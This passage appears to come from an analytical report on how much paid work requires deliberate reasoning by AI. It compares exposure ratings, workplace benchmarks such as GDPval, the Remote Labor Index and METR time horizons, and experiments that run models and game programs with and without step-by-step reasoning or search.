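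Bick and colleagues also found that, for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do the task use AI for it. Task ratings can't explain why one claims handler might use AI to write letters while another with the same files and software doesn't.

The survey also gives reason to doubt usage measures taken from chat records. Programs that classify conversations usually have the text but not the user's job. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were classified under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract may be counted there instead of under drafting legal documents. The survey relies on people's memories, but it links each use to a known occupation.

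### Why exposure does not measure the need for reasoning

Even a perfectly reliable exposure score would not show how much work needs deliberate reasoning, because AI can fail to speed up a task for reasons unrelated to how much thought it takes. People who fit car windscreens had no exposed tasks in 2023 on any of the study's measures. A skilled fitter may do most of the job by recognition, but a language model can't physically handle the glass. Lawyers' presentations to judges and juries can demand a great deal of deliberation, but their rating went from E2 in 2023 to E0 in the November study, apparently because they happen in person.

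Exposed tasks are just as mixed. Eloundou and colleagues gave their raters the example of applying theoretical expertise to create new technology, a task for computer scientists that surely needs deliberate reasoning. They labelled it exposed (E1), saying that a model could learn the theory in training. But a task counts as exposed if AI saves half the time, so the model might write the code and the report while the scientist does all the reasoning.

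Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations where critical thinking matters more tended to have lower exposure, while those that depend on writing or programming had higher exposure. These exposure scores reflect what raters expected of the models of 2023, and nobody had tested the models on the tasks, so the scores are not a reliable estimate of where pattern completion stops. The finding also describes whole occupations, so it can't show which tasks within them need critical thinking.

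In the November study, by contrast, the instructions told raters to assume an AI agent with "general reasoning" that could make plans, browse the web and use office software. Tasks labelled E1 could include breaking an ambiguous problem into parts. Reading legal documents to establish the facts and issues moved from E2 to E1 for judges, as did preparing legal briefs for lawyers. An analyst who treated these labels as evidence of what pattern completion can do would be counting tasks that the raters assumed a reasoning system would perform.

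The change in ratings between 2023 and 2026 does not show how much reasoning contributed. About 18 per cent of the tasks that GPT-4 had labelled E2 rose to E1, but the assumed system had also gained web access and office tools, and both the raters and their instructions had changed. To isolate reasoning, researchers would have to rate each task for the same system with reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else fixed. If exposure were 50 per cent with it on and 30 per cent with it off, the raters would be attributing 20 percentage points to reasoning. None of these studies made that comparison, and it would still give only the raters' opinion of an effect that experimenters can test directly.

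Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give each task three separate ratings, which show why a task is out of AI's reach in a way that a single exposure score cannot. They estimate that 40.2 per cent of American working time goes on purely digital tasks that need no more than contextual judgement and face no professional or legal barrier. Professional standards, laws and the need for a morally responsible person rule out a further 19.6 per cent. The ratings do not show whether AI would need to reason to do the tasks within reach, because the category of contextual judgement includes both recognition and deliberation.

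### A checklist for headline percentages

A reader can work out what a published percentage means by asking a few questions. The table applies them to the 80 per cent figure and to a more alarming one. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) calculated that 93.2 per cent of the occupations it studied would be at moderate or higher risk of displacement by 2030.

| Question | 80% (Eloundou and colleagues) | 93.2% (Gupta and Kumar) |
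|---|---|---|
| A percentage of what? | American workers | 236 occupations in finance, law, healthcare, sales and office work |
| What is the threshold? | At least 10% of an occupation's tasks exposed | A score of at least 0.35 out of 1 |
| What does the score measure? | Whether AI could halve the time a task takes | AI ability, multiplied by how much of the workflow an agent could handle and by expected adoption |
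| Which AI system does it assume? | A text-only model of early 2023, plus possible software | Agents that complete whole workflows |
| Who or what set the scores? | People familiar with OpenAI's models, and GPT-4 | A formula based on AI test results and keywords in task descriptions |
| How does it treat the future? | Tasks that need additional software count half | It forecasts adoption in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2030 |
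| Does it separate tasks for which AI must reason? | No | No |

Gupta and Kumar's results depend heavily on the threshold for "high risk", which starts at 0.65. Credit analysts and judges score between 0.43 and 0.47. Their keywords are also crude. A sales task containing the word "negotiate" loses a quarter of its workflow score because it involves dealing with people, but a task that involves consulting clients to resolve problems loses nothing, even though it also requires dealing with people.

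The scores are easier to trust if the researchers also published results for other weights and other raters, and if someone has compared the scores with a survey of actual use. If the researchers report only one figure, an analyst can't tell whether an equally reasonable choice of weights or raters would have halved it. Even if every task in a job is exposed, the work might still take half as many hours as before, or AI might cost more than the time it saves is worth.

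## Testing AI on complete pieces of paid work

An exposure rating is a prediction, which researchers can test by giving AI the work and evaluating the results. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) began with tasks on which GPT-4 had predicted that a language model would save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time. They then asked experienced workers to judge the answers that 41 models gave. The workers considered 60 per cent of the answers usable without changes, but the share ranged from 69 per cent in installation and repair to 50 per cent in legal work, even though every task had met the same 10 per cent threshold.

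Measurements like these should replace ratings where they exist, but most jobs have none. OpenAI's test GDPval covers fewer than 5 per cent of American occupations, and Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that its tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce. The measurements also seem to contradict each other. In 2026 the best systems matched or beat professionals on about three quarters of GDPval's tasks but completed less than a sixth of the freelance projects in another test, the Remote Labor Index.

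### Office work compared with a professional's

For GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and had them write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, and take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field investigators' reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

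Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's product with the human one, without labels showing which is which. In the published results for 220 of the tasks, each comparison took over an hour on average, and two graders agreed 71 per cent of the time. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human product in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties.

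Newer models have scores only on a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5 led it with 1861 points, as *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports. Those points can't be converted into a share of tasks, because in the version that Brand and Burnham describe, an AI judge compares models with each other, not with a person.

Patwardhan and colleagues also ran two reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and their results improved as effort increased. So writing out more steps helps on ordinary office work as well as on mathematics. But even the low setting allows some reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the work these models could do by pattern completion alone.

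GDPval's main weakness is that each request contains everything the worker needs to know. It leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software, personal data or conversations with other people.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include floor plans, music arrangements, data visualisations and animations of a set of earbuds. On average, they took the freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

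Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if a majority think its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judgement than it seems, because almost every project failed in 2025 and evaluators who rejected everything without examining it would always have agreed.

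The best agent of October 2025 completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, and those it completed made up only 1.2 per cent of the total price of all the projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported completion rates of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no margin of error. With 240 projects, chance could move the top score by almost five points in either direction.

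Better models explain only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham say the first agents had an hour for each project and little useful software. The agents of July 2026 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a high reasoning setting and a second AI to criticise their work.

The index has a serious drawback as a measure of how much work needs deliberate reasoning. Most of its projects call for images, video, sound or 3D models, so an AI can fail because it sees poorly or can't operate the software. Evaluators of the 2025 agents found poor quality in 46 per cent of the submissions, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted files in 18 per cent. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Low scores are good evidence that AI can't yet replace the freelancer, but they only weakly suggest that a lack of reasoning is the cause.

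### Written answers judged by workers

The survey by Mertens and colleagues covers far more kinds of work, but in less depth. GPT-5 wrote short, realistic assignments for 6,648 of the tasks in O*NET, each including all the information needed to complete it. The models answered in no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that they came from AI. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better.

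Across 60,000 ratings, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, 50 per cent at least 8, and 27 per cent scored 9. The success rate of the best models of each period on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 per cent in spring 2024 to over 70 per cent by summer 2025. If that pace continued, success rates on most of the tasks would reach 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, a projection that Mertens and colleagues regard as an upper bound.

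The survey's models date from June 2023 to August 2025. Developers began training models to reason during that period, and such training had become common by the end of it, so the overall figures combine models that were trained to reason with models that were not.

The "waves" and "tides" of the title are two ways AI could improve, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, each new generation of AI will suddenly become able to do a narrow band of longer tasks, and the workers who do them will have little warning. This is a wave. If it falls gently, each generation will improve a little at everything, which is a tide. Mertens and colleagues found a gentle fall, from 60 per cent success to about 53 per cent for a task ten times as long. The slope they calculated from METR's software tests would have meant a fall from 60 to 34 per cent.

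Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for this contrast. Leaving out METR's very short tasks made little difference. Combining many models in one curve could have flattened it, but the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper, and even the steepest were much flatter than METR's. Workers' estimates of how long tasks take are surely inaccurate, but they would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the gap. Mertens and colleagues think it more likely that the tasks differ, since METR's usually have one right answer and theirs often don't.

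Another possibility is that graders missed more errors in longer tasks, which would make the curve look flatter than it should. The survey's main weakness is that nobody used the answers. A worker who reads 700 words about a problem that would take ten hours to solve may not do the work needed to find the mistakes.

### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures success on over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals first do most of the tasks to establish how long each takes. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the result. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. The agent itself usually takes much less time.

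To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100 per cent success on short tasks to near zero on long ones. One way to write it is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₁₀(*H* / *T*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *T* is the time a person takes, *H* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. When *T* equals *H*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50 per cent. For 80 per cent success, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39. The length must therefore be *H* divided by 10 to the power 1.39/*b*.

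If an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours and *b* is 2, its 80 per cent horizon is only about two hours. A firm that can't redo half the work should look at the 80 per cent horizon.

The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons grows as the curve gets flatter. The overall curve from the survey by Mertens and colleagues has a *b* of 0.27. It crosses 50 per cent at about 100 hours and would reach 80 per cent only for tasks of around three seconds, far shorter than any in the survey. A time horizon is a poor summary of such a flat curve. It also makes progress look dramatic, because raising success from 50 to 52 per cent doubles the horizon. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found in METR's data, doubling it would require a rise from 50 to 58 per cent.

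Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, according to the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so the strongest systems now fail on few of them. The human times for many of the longest tasks are also guesses.

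A model can be reliable on some tasks at its 50 per cent horizon and consistently fail others of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A manager who learns which tasks it always completes can hand those over with confidence.

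The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than colleagues who already know the code. A 12-hour horizon therefore equals less than 12 hours of work by an experienced employee. The main weakness is that the tasks come from a narrow field and have clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

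### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | What counts as success | Best published result | Success on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Product at least as good as a professional's | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | Falls steadily |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the whole project | 15.8% (Fable 5) | Level or slightly higher |
| *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* | A manager would accept the answer unedited | Over 70% on 90-minute tasks (models of 2025) | Falls gently |
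| METR's time horizons | The result passes automatic tests | 50% on 12-hour tasks (Opus 4.6), and longer for newer models | Falls steeply |

The Remote Labor Index has the longest projects and the lowest scores, but the kind of work seems to matter more than its length. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer. AI still can't do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but it can finish in minutes some coding and digital art jobs that take people hours.

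Another cause is that the tests remove context. All four use self-contained tasks, because graders need to know what a correct result looks like. In the claims office, a tester would put the photographs, the two drivers' statements and the right version of the policy in one folder. The handler had to discover that the policy had changed a month before the accident, but the test would leave out that step and the phone call to the angry customer.

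Patwardhan and colleagues measured this effect by cutting their instructions to 42 per cent of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. In another test, APEX-Agents, the useful files are mixed in with irrelevant ones. Its tasks take bankers, consultants and lawyers only about two hours, but Brand and Burnham list a top score of 30 per cent in February 2026, when GDPval's was 74. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since the designers of APEX-Agents deliberately made its tasks hard for AI.

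The standard the work has to meet also makes a large difference, and it is higher for a settlement letter, which has to be right, than for a rough summary that a colleague only has to be able to use. GPT-5 beat the professional in 39 per cent of GDPval comparisons, so it lost at most 61 per cent. When other experts reviewed products that had lost, they called about 29 per cent of them bad or catastrophic, and their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. At most about 18 per cent of all GPT-5's products were therefore unfit for use (0.29 × 61). This means GPT-5 succeeds 39 per cent of the time if its work has to beat a professional's, and at least about 82 per cent of the time if the work only has to be usable.

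### When one mistake ruins the project

An AI system that is good at every step of a project can still fail at most projects. Suppose that an agent handles a large insurance claim in 50 steps and gets each step right 98 per cent of the time. If nobody catches its errors and any error spoils the result, its chance of success is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. The chance would be about 80 per cent for a claim with 11 steps and about 50 per cent for one with 34. This is another way to see why METR's two horizons are so far apart.

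The analyst firm Signal65 found that the best model it had tested completed 98.6 per cent of single jobs but only about 90 per cent of five-step workflows for IT professionals. Compounding the single-job failure rate over five steps would alone lower the completion rate to 93 per cent, and the extra work of retrieving information between steps accounts for the rest of the drop.

Error-checking greatly changes the result. The table assumes that a checker looks at every step and that the agent corrects every error the checker finds.

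| Share of errors caught | Errors left per 100 steps | Chance that a 50-step project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 36% |
| 50% | 1 | 61% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 82% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 90% |

Catching 90 per cent of an agent's errors helps a project as much as having the agent make a tenth as many. Firms already rely on this when people do the work, for example by having a second person read a contract.

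However, the calculation applies only to work in which every step depends on the ones before it. With 500 steps instead of 50 and no checking, the chance of success would drop from 36 per cent to 0.004 per cent. Mertens and colleagues found a fall of less than seven percentage points when tasks became ten times as long, so the tasks in their survey can't be such chains. They suggest that success depends on the number of linked steps, which need not grow in proportion to the time. For example, a long report with ten separate parts can still be good enough if one part is weak.

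METR, by contrast, excludes long tasks that people could easily split into independent pieces. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Part of the difference in slope may therefore come from METR's choice of tasks, and an analyst should apply its steep curve only to work with the same structure. Unlike a pile of windscreen claims, the disputed collision has that structure, because a mistake about where one car was undermines everything that follows.

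### Whether checking is itself deliberate reasoning

Some errors can be caught without deliberate reasoning. A few lines of code could have detected that a video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A person can spot other errors at a glance, such as a chart that runs off the edge of the page, and a model that can read images may be able to do the same by pattern completion.

Other errors show up only when someone works through the material. For one project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom as a 3D model and produce realistic pictures of it. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and unfinished. A checker has to open the 3D model, find the same view and compare it with the picture to discover this. A person needs deliberate reasoning to do that, much as they would to add up the suspicious repair invoice line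 by line.

AI systems do better when developers make them check their work. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and inspect every page before submitting them. It then looked at its own work in 97 per cent of attempts, up from 15 per cent, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work and produced better results when a separate AI critic sent it back for changes. Both experiments used systems that were already reasoning, so they don't show which of the checks depended on reasoning.

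AI checkers also miss many errors. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its acceptance rate for older models' projects roughly matched that of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. Even if it recognised every good project, about two thirds of those it approved were unacceptable. Repeating the check may not help, because the judge can miss the same kind of error every time. If it could never detect half of all errors, the 50-step project would succeed at most 61 per cent of the time.

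People can find more of the errors, but their time is expensive. On the GDPval tasks with published results, a professional needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempt in about four and a half minutes, which makes it look 90 times as fast. Patwardhan and colleagues then assumed that the professional reviews every attempt and redoes the whole task whenever the AI's version isn't better than a human's. With GPT-5's 39 per cent win rate, the expected time is

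4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The professional is then only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, the same method was slower than working without AI. If every AI attempt were good enough but each review still took 109 minutes, the professional would be only about 3.6 times as fast.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since a professional would often repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and would get quicker at reviewing with practice. But Brand and Burnham expect people to spend more of their time checking as AI carries out more tasks. If a professional has to reason through the AI's answer before anyone can rely on it, an analyst should count that time as deliberate work, even if the AI produced the answer by pattern completion.

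## Comparing AI with and without step-by-step reasoning

Tests of paid work compare AI with professionals, so they don't show how much of an AI system's success depends on its reasoning. The loss test can show this if the same system does the same tasks with and without step-by-step reasoning. Board games allow the cleanest comparison, because a programmer can remove the part of a game program that searches ahead without changing anything else.

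### Game programs without search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes the board position as input, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A separate search procedure then tries promising moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and searches further ahead along the best lines. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered both the complete program and the network alone in a tournament of Go programs, with five seconds allowed per move. The network alone played the move to which it gave the highest probability.

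The complete program, the best of 2017, had a rating of 5,185, while the network without search had a rating of 3,055. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four, so with a gap of 2,130 points the network would almost never beat the complete program. Yet the network was only 89 points behind the best program of 2015, the version of AlphaGo that used search to defeat the European champion.

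*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared two well-known chess programs with and without search. The table gives their ratings in a tournament between programs.

| | Most probable move | Best-rated next position | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The two columns without search differ in how a program uses its network. It can play the move to which the network gives the highest probability, or it can have the network rate the position after every legal move and choose the best. The second method already looks one move ahead. AlphaZero's loss is 693 points if that counts as deliberation and 478 if it doesn't.

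The size of the loss also depends on the measure used. On 10,000 chess puzzles, Leela solved 99.6 per cent with search and 95.9 per cent when it rated only the positions one move ahead. Its success rate fell by less than four percentage points, but the number of failures rose about tenfold.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network, which never searches. It learned to predict how Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that does search, evaluated every legal move in positions from 10 million games. The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. This may be because people resign lost games that a program would play on, and because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When the network's top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, Stockfish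 confirmed this and chose between them, because the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game.

These results resemble those for grandmasters at blitz, who also play very well with little time to search, but measurably worse than in slower games. However, a chess or Go board shows the player everything relevant and the rules never change, and paid work rarely has either of these features.

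### Written steps in the models of 2024

Language models have no separate search procedure to remove, so experimenters first compared prompts. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written-out steps.) They told each model to answer immediately in one prompt and to think step by step in the other.

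Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by as much as 67 percentage points on school mathematics problems and 42 points on harder mathematics. It made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,218 comparisons from 110 earlier papers. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1 to 56.8 per cent. On MMLU, a broad exam, up to 95 per cent of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

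To find out why, they split problem-solving into planning and execution. A model first wrote a plan as a short program or a set of logical statements. It then answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to ordinary software. The plan alone usually produced only a small part of the gain. Working through it in writing produced much more, and using software generally did better still. Written steps therefore seem to have helped these models mainly by keeping track of intermediate results.

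Some tasks for which a model needs written steps don't need a reasoning model, because a spreadsheet could do the calculation. An analyst should already have subtracted these routine tasks using the manual test.

Two of the results bear more directly on office work. A set of questions about legal arguments was one of the few tests outside mathematics and logic where step-by-step reasoning produced large gains. On a test of free-form writing, planning the response first helped only slightly. These results describe an earlier generation of models. The 14 models tested wrote out steps only when prompted or by default, and none had the intensive training in reasoning that later models received.

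### One model in both modes

Turning on reasoning mode in later models helps with tasks well beyond mathematics, but the benefits are very uneven. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning mode improved the recognition of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, but had mixed effects on judging Amazon reviews. A customer-service department could probably leave it off when separating happy customers from unhappy ones, but might want it on when distinguishing disappointment from anger. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a broader set of tests in which reasoning improved results on algorithms, arithmetic, formal logic and strategic games, but helped little or even hurt on simple factual questions. This suggests that reasoning helps more with programming than with looking up facts, although a question about an algorithm is much smaller than a programming job.

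The most detailed comparison is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and to pass a group, a model has to answer all four questions correctly four times each.

Most of the models reasoned at least a little even at their lowest setting, but no reasoning was reported for three of Google's. The table shows the percentage of groups that each of two of these three models passed.

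| Type of question | Gemini 3.6 Flash, no reasoning | Gemini 3.6 Flash, high | Gemini 4 Argon, no reasoning | Gemini 4 Argon, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | 2 | 70 | 48 | 87 |
| Reasoning and language | 6 | 49 | 53 | 89 |
| Space and position | 5 | 35 | 53 | 72 |
| Vision | 15 | 29 | 67 | 67 |

Reasoning improved Argon's results by 39 points in mathematics but did not improve its results in vision. Flash gained 14 points in vision, but a small amount of reasoning was enough for the full gain. Across the 18 models, more reasoning raised average scores by only two points for counting objects, compared with about 28 points for following awkward constraints, such as rules about the format of an answer.

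About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. If a model counts three mugs where there are four, longer reasoning based on that count won't help. In the claims office, reasoning could help a model compare two drivers' accounts, but not if it has misidentified which side of the car is dented.

People showed the opposite pattern, with their highest accuracy on visual questions and their lowest on mathematics and language. People therefore seem to answer the visual questions by recognition, while current models can't answer them reliably even with reasoning. An analyst who assumed that AI could do by pattern completion whatever people do by recognition would misjudge these tasks.

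Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the figures don't describe ordinary requests. Their standard, which requires all 16 answers to be right, also magnifies small differences. Argon answered 94.1 per cent of single attempts correctly with high reasoning and 88.7 per cent without, but this gap of about five points grew to 20 under the stricter standard. That standard matters for a firm that wants to run a process thousands of times without anybody checking, but a worker who reads every answer would hardly notice the difference.

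Misleading text can cancel the benefit of reasoning, much as a misread image can. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), reasoning mode raised the accuracy of two Chinese models by about 10 and 13 points when they had only the question. When the experimenters added misleading information, one model's gain shrank to two or three points, and the other did worse with reasoning than without it after reading two misleading passages. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models judging the reliability of sources treated those with impossible statistics almost exactly like those with valid ones, whether reasoning mode was on or off. In work such as checking invoices, reasoning helps little if the model never notices that an invoice is suspicious.

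### Office work in both modes

The closest thing to a comparison of office work with reasoning on and off comes from Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval. In March 2026, the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* rated Claude Opus 4.6 at 1606 with reasoning and 1579 without, and the margins of error overlapped. In June, it rated the model's successor, Opus 4.7, at 1753 with reasoning and 1677 without. By the usual formula for such ratings, a judge would prefer the work done with reasoning about 54 per cent of the time for Opus 4.6 and 61 per cent for Opus 4.7.

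These differences are surprisingly small, since people would expect office work to need more thought than counting mugs. They may also overstate the effect of reasoning, because the versions with reasoning ran at "max" effort and those without at "high". Effort affects scores by itself. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, which tests long office projects, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1796 at max effort and 1681 at high. The two tests use different scales, so we can't subtract one gap from the other, but effort could plausibly explain much of the 76-point difference for Opus 4.7.

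The test probably also understates the gap. The models work as agents that can browse the web and run commands on a computer over many turns (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Switching off reasoning mode removes the private thinking between actions, but an agent can still work step by step. It can write a small program, look at the output and correct any errors it notices, using the record of its earlier turns as a scratchpad.

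Effort and working as an agent have opposite effects, and these ratings don't show which is larger. A fair test would keep effort the same in both modes and include a version that has to produce the finished document in one attempt. The newest leaderboards don't help, because they mostly compare levels of effort. In late November 2026, none of the top 15 entries on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* was labeled as working without reasoning.

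### Answers that contain their own reasoning

The same problem affects a model that simply answers a question. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics and science questions to Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, and to an older model of similar size that had never learned a separate reasoning mode. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, they measured accuracy and response length in tokens.

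| | Correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 63% | 11,395 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 24% | 4,062 |
| Older model | 7% | 1,729 |

With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B left the space for private reasoning empty and reasoned in the visible answer instead, where it wrote words such as "wait" and started again. Wang and colleagues used another AI model to classify answers from three sizes of Qwen3 and found reasoning in at least 92 per cent of those written with the mode off. The prompt may have encouraged this, since the example they print includes the instruction to "reason step by step".

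Switching off reasoning mode therefore lowered the score by 39 points, but removing all written steps would probably lower it more. To measure that drop, an experimenter has to make the model answer first or limit its response to a few words. Sprague and colleagues, for example, checked that the models' direct answers came early in the response.

This remedy works for a sum or a yes-or-no decision but not for a report, because a report's early paragraphs are part of the finished text and also help the model write the later ones. For long documents, "without reasoning" can only mean without a separate draft or plan.

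### Reasoning that training has absorbed

Training can also turn deliberation into pattern completion. AlphaGo Zero was designed to do this. Its search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, and training then adjusted the network to make that move more probable. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and the cycle continued for 29 million games. The network that scored 3,055 without search had therefore learned from the searches in those games. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues likewise learned from evaluations that would have taken Stockfish about 8,864 days on a single processor.

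Training on written reasoning may change language models in a similar way. Wang and colleagues trained copies of one model on different examples. The copy trained only on direct solutions solved 53 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. A copy also trained on long reasoning solved 77 per cent with reasoning switched off, but its answers were about seven times as long, so it had at least partly moved its reasoning into the answer.

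Better training can separate the two effects to some extent. Wang and colleagues found a training recipe that shortened such answers to 585 tokens, from 1,085 with standard training, without reducing accuracy. *TACLer* (2026) describes joint training in both modes as a kind of compression, in which the model learns to express improved reasoning in shorter responses. These results suggest that models absorb some of the reasoning during training, but they don't show how much, because the remaining text may still contain a few crucial steps.

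The change resembles the way a trainee's deliberate work becomes recognition with practice. Whether the quick answer once took deliberation doesn't matter to an employer, but it matters a great deal to a forecaster, because a 2026 model with reasoning switched off differs from the model that would exist if nobody had built one that could reason. The 2026 model's results show how much work pattern completion can do now, but they overstate what it could have done before reasoning models existed.

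### Whether the steps produced the answer

Reading the reasoning a model writes is not a substitute for the experiment, because the written steps may have had little to do with the answer. A model that writes ten careful steps before settling a claim may not have needed them. Kelly and colleagues examined a set of failures that included 132 in which a model had made a mistake in a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

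Written steps can also be unnecessary. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning on tasks such as recognising palindromes. One model did worse with reasoning, and another did about equally well either way on tasks it had nearly mastered. Counting every task where a model writes out its reasoning would therefore overstate how many tasks need it.

A model that doesn't write out its steps may still do something like reasoning internally. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a deeper network could use its layers to carry out successive steps of a calculation. They compared small chess networks of the same total size but different depths, and found that a network with two layers solved 55 per cent of puzzles while one with 16 solved 81 per cent. This is consistent with their suggestion, but deeper networks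 might do better for other reasons.

The loss test avoids these problems by comparing results instead of explanations. It can show that a model did worse on a task without written steps, but not what the model was doing in either case.

### What direct answers were worth at work

The best evidence of how valuable pattern completion was by itself comes from workplaces that used AI before reasoning models existed, because later models have absorbed so much reasoning. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2023) studied customer-support agents at a business software company. An assistant based on a version of GPT-3 suggested replies during customer chats, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

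Agents with the assistant resolved more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained little. This is probably because the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and suggested what they would have said. It gave beginners patterns that their colleagues had taken months or years to learn.

In a randomised experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked professionals such as marketers, consultants and managers to write press releases, short reports and delicate emails, and gave half of them access to ChatGPT. Those with access finished considerably sooner, and experienced people from the same occupations gave their work higher marks. The gap between weaker and stronger writers also narrowed.

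Both studies show that employers could gain from AI that answered immediately. But they compare people with and without AI, rather than AI with and without step-by-step reasoning. The support agents still had to judge whether a suggestion suited the customer, so they could supply any deliberation the assistant lacked. The writing tasks were short and self-contained, and depended little on exact facts. A press release can be good without step-by-step reasoning, but a letter settling the junction claim has to blame the right driver to be of any use.

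### A share that belongs to one model

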